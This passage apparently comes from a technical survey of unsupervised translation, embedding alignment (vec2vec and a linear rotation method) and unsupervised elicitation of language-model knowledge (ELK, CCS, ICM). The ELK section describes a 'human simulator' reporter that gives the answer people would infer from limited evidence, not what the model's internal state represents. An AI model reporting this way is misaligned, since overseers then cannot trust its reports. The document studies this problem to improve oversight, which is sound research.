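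These methods worked well for pairs such as English and Spanish but failed almost completely for some more distant pairs, such as English and Finnish. Dar notes that many of them relied on words that the languages share or on word frequencies, and Klingon might not provide that help. A name spelled the same way in both languages works much like an anchor pair.

### Why a richer language can be easier to translate

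Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask when translation without paired examples is possible in principle. Their motivating case is sperm whale communication. They imagine a mermaid fluent in both English and whale, and define the correct translation, T*, as the one she would give.

Matching the distribution of English text would be the wrong goal, since whales do not talk about smartphones. The learner instead has a prior ρ(y), which measures how plausible an English text y is as a translation. A language model that has read a description of whale life might provide one. Given source texts x₁, …, x_m, the learner chooses from a family of translators Θ the translator T that maximizes

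ρ(T(x₁)) × ρ(T(x₂)) × … × ρ(T(x_m)).

The main analysis allows only one-to-one translators. Otherwise the learner could do best by translating everything as the single most plausible sentence.

In the first of two simplified models of language, each sentence states a relation between two things. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with four English sentences and three Welsh ones:

| English | Welsh |
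|---|---|
| sharks eat salmon | bwytaodd siarc eog |
| salmon eat herring | bwytaodd eog bennog |
| sharks eat sharks | bwytaodd siarc siarc |
| herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans) | |

The learner does not know which sentences match. If it has worked out that "bwytaodd" is the verb and that the eater comes first, it can assign the three Welsh animals to the four English ones in 24 ways. Only one assignment turns every Welsh sentence into a sentence on the English list. "Siarc" must mean shark, because only sharks eat their own kind, and this determines the other two words. If we delete the sentence about cannibal sharks from both languages, a second assignment also makes every translated sentence true, with "siarc" as salmon, "eog" as herring and "bennog" as mysidacea.

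For random networks of such relations, the error of the learned translator is, with 99% probability and up to a constant factor, at most

log n/(α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n/m).

Here r and n are the numbers of things that the source and target languages can name, d is the average number of relations per thing, m is the number of source sentences, and α measures how far the two networks agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). More sentences shrink the second term but not the first, which covers ambiguities like the one that arises without the cannibal sharks. Quadrupling d can offset a halving of α, so a language with more relations per thing can be translated even when the networks agree less.

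The constants in the full theorem are large. Suppose both languages name the same 100,000 things, a tenth of all possible relations hold, and the networks agree completely. Even with unlimited sentences, the theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 9%, and with 1,000 things it guarantees nothing. Results were more encouraging in small simulations with up to ten things in each language, where accuracy rose as the source language named more of them.

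The second model assumes nothing about grammar. It assumes that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in any language, and that these make up a random fraction α of all texts. A wrong translator will sometimes turn a sensible text into nonsense. If α is 0.1 and a translator gets 100 texts wrong, the chance that none of the results is nonsense is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. A larger family of translators contains more that could escape by luck, so the bound on the error is of order

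ln |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)),

where |Θ| is the number of translators in the family and |T| is roughly the number of texts the source language can express. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches this up to a constant. With true pairs, the error would be of order ln |Θ|/m. As long as the language is rich enough, missing pairs therefore raise the amount of data needed by a factor of about 1/α, or ten in this example. That is far milder than the penalty for missing pairs in regression with Gaussian noise.

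The result is this favorable because the model places nonsense at random. A translator that swaps north and south turns most sensible texts into other sensible texts, so it could make far more than 100 errors without being caught. Goldwasser and colleagues expect real knowledge about the world to expose most such swaps. In their example, someone returns from a reef and mentions seeing many sea turtles. GPT-3 gave the passage a probability of about 10⁻²². When a mistranslation consistently replaced the reef with an ocean basin, the probability fell to about 10⁻²⁵, presumably because sea turtles do not live deep in the ocean. A translator could hide this error by changing the turtles too, but each change creates more places where it could be caught.

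Both theorems also assume that the family contains the right translator and that the prior never rules out a correct translation. They show that the data contain enough information, but finding the translator could still take too much computation. Success would also be hard to recognize. Millions of fluent, consistent translations would be a good sign, but Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility that two beings could talk through an erroneous translator and both find the conversation natural.

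### Translating between the embeddings of different models

Researchers can test this directly with text embeddings. A text embedding represents a whole passage as a list of numbers, often 768, and two models give the same passage completely different lists. The intended mapping takes the first model's embedding of a passage to the second model's embedding of the same passage. Anyone with both models can embed the same passages with each and use the resulting pairs to test a learned mapping, while keeping those pairs out of training.

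Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator called vec2vec on two sets of a million passages with none in common. It combines the adversarial and cycle losses of CycleGAN with a loss that preserves the similarities between embeddings, so that passages close together in one space stay close in the other. They tested whether each translated embedding was closer to its true partner than to any other candidate, using 800 candidates for tweets and 8,192 for the other data.

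| Test | True partner ranked first |
|---|---|
| Five text models, passages like those in training | 82% to 100% |
| Same models, tweets | 53% to 100% |
| Same models, medical records | 1% to 100% |
| From a text model to CLIP, trained partly on images | 0% to 35% |
| From CLIP to a text model | 0% to 72% |

The ranges cover different pairs of models. The results on ordinary passages are strong evidence that unpaired data can determine how meanings correspond. The ability to translate embeddings also creates a security risk. From translated embeddings alone, Jha and colleagues recovered some information about up to 80% of the emails in a sample of 50.

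Performance fell sharply as the texts or the models became less alike. Training was also unstable. When the two models were built on the same underlying network, 14 of 15 random starts reached 80% accuracy, but only 3 of 15 did when the networks differed. For one pair of models, removing the loss that preserves similarities reduced accuracy from 91% to 0%, and the true partner ranked 4,197th on average, about the same as chance. Removing the cycle loss also reduced accuracy to 0%.

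The right mapping turned out to be simple. Dar restricted the translator to linear maps and fitted it without adversarial training:

1. Group each model's embeddings into 20 clusters.
2. Match the two sets of clusters by comparing how similar the clusters within each set are to one another.
3. Use the matched clusters to find approximate partners for individual embeddings, and fit a rotation to these pairs.
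4. Apply the rotation, find better partners and fit again.

Repeating the first two steps 30 times and combining the results protects against a bad match. With 60,000 sentences instead of two million, the method ranked the true partner first in 96% to 100% of cases across the same five text models. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics chip. For one pair of models, it sometimes settled on a worse solution but was still right about 90% of the time.

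A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, far fewer than the number of ways to reshuffle a million passages. As in the linear setting of Gulrajani and Hashimoto, the rotation is unique if no rotation except the identity leaves the cloud of embeddings unchanged. Real embeddings appear to be irregular enough to meet this condition. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that rotations learned without pairs can also translate between embeddings of different people's brain scans, recorded while they looked at natural images.

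Whether it would work for Klingon depends on why the shapes agree. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives one answer for a class of models trained to give similar representations to two views of the same thing. Two such models trained on different kinds of observations of the same world learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training pairs connect the same states of that world. If each pair is instead an observation and a corrupted copy of it, the representation reflects the type of data more than the world.

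The text models in these experiments were trained on English text about the same world, and the test passages came from one collection. Klingon texts would describe other places, animals and customs, so their embeddings might have a different shape. The weak results with CLIP suggest that such differences matter.

### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

Even a model that had matched the two languages perfectly might not report what it had learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu studied this problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge, in 2021. They considered a reporter, a system trained to answer people's questions using another model's internal state. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes two forms the reporter could take. A "direct translator" gives the answer that the model's internal state represents, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a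 person would infer from the limited evidence they have.

Suppose a model monitors a hospital's vaccine freezer using a power meter, a door sensor and a thermometer. The staff see only the thermometer's display. They train a reporter to answer "Are the vaccines cold?", using their own answers as labels.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Staff's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezer works, display correct | yes | yes | yes |
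| Freezer fails, display correct | no | no | no |
| Freezer fails, display stuck | no | yes | yes |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters have zero loss. Adding the third makes training favor the human simulator over the direct translator, because the staff's label is wrong there. If 2% of the labels contain such mistakes, the human simulator fits the data 2 percentage points better, and collecting more labels of the same quality makes that advantage clearer. The model that predicts what researchers would conclude about a Klingon phrase is also a human simulator.

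*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes to train a language model with evaluators of varying quality and tell it which kind of evaluator to expect. The model can then learn something about how its answers should change as oversight improves. After training, developers would ask for the behavior an ideal evaluator would reward. But two models can give the same answers for every evaluator used in training and still differ for the ideal one, so the method relies on the model extending the pattern correctly.

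### Arbitrary features can be consistent

If human labels favor the wrong reporter, one might try to do without them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues, looks inside a model for something that behaves like knowledge. For each question, it builds two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then records the model's activations, the numbers inside its network, for both texts. A probe, which is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, gives the first text a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. Training minimizes

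(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

added up over the questions. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering one half to everything.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this loss does not favor knowledge over any other yes-or-no feature. Let h be any rule that gives each question a 0 or a 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is zero because 1 − p⁻ = h = p⁺, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is always 0. With ten questions, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rules achieve zero loss.

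A second theorem covers imperfect probes. After a small correction that makes the loss symmetric, reversing a probe's answers to any set of questions leaves its loss unchanged. These reversals play the same role as the reshuffling of inputs in unpaired translation. Reversing every answer turns a truth detector into a falsehood detector with the same loss, so researchers use known answers to determine which of the two a probe is.

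Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems show only that such probes exist. A simple probe may be unable to represent most of them, and training may not find them. They therefore tested which probes training finds, using film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many CCS probes had instead learned to identify perfectly which of the two words had been added.

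They then added a sentence in which a character called Alice gives an opinion, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, although they may only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt. In a subtler test, earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then matched Alice's answers on that topic, while two simpler unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right answers. Probes trained on true labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information was present in the activations, but the unsupervised objective did not select it.

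Burns argued that few features in a model behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model can predict Internet text better if it represents what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. The number of features may matter less than how to choose among them. Ten well-chosen questions with known answers could in principle single out one feature among 1,000, but only questions that experts get wrong can separate the model's knowledge from expert opinion.

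### Elicitation without labels since 2025

Later results were much better than these objections might suggest. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels with a high score

w · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions).

The probability P comes from a pretrained model, and w is a weight. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all express one concept. Labels would also be predictable if they were all the same, so the second part penalizes contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to one math problem as true. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps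 changes that raise the score.

Models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct labels at judging math solutions and recognizing common misconceptions. They beat models trained on crowdsourced human labels at judging which response was more helpful and harmless. ICM was 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, while people were about 60% accurate. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

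Consistency alone cannot explain this success. When each label marks one of two responses as more helpful, reversing every label creates no contradictions, so the preference for the right version must come from what the pretrained model has learned about the word "helpful". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a similar theoretical account, in which coherence favors behavior that is simple by the pretrained model's standard. The search uses no labels, but the whole process, including pretraining, is semi-supervised. The pretrained model thus supplies the kind of prior that Christiano did not know how to write down, though it is not guaranteed to be the correct one.

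Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a case where the intended concept is not prominent in the pretrained model. They made up a judge who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. No search for coherent labels could have found this preference, because neither the poems nor the question contained any evidence of it.

A more worrying case is when the model represents the right concept but another concept is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with political statements that had two unrelated labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning. Most methods predicted political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. Performance also dropped on math problems when a character in the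 prompt agreed at random with one of two solutions.

Their other tests changed the mix of examples. In one, either 99% or all of the computer commands used for training were safe, as they might be for a developer looking for rare attacks. Another mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which have no objectively right answer, to test whether the methods would be confident only about the math. No method performed reliably on any of the three challenges.

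Canavan and colleagues included methods that learn from labels on easy tasks, such as judging which of two numbers is larger, and then move to harder ones. They also combined these with unsupervised methods, hoping the easy labels would rule out irrelevant concepts. In addition, they trained sets of several probes, hoping at least one would track truth. Both of these additions sometimes helped, but not reliably.
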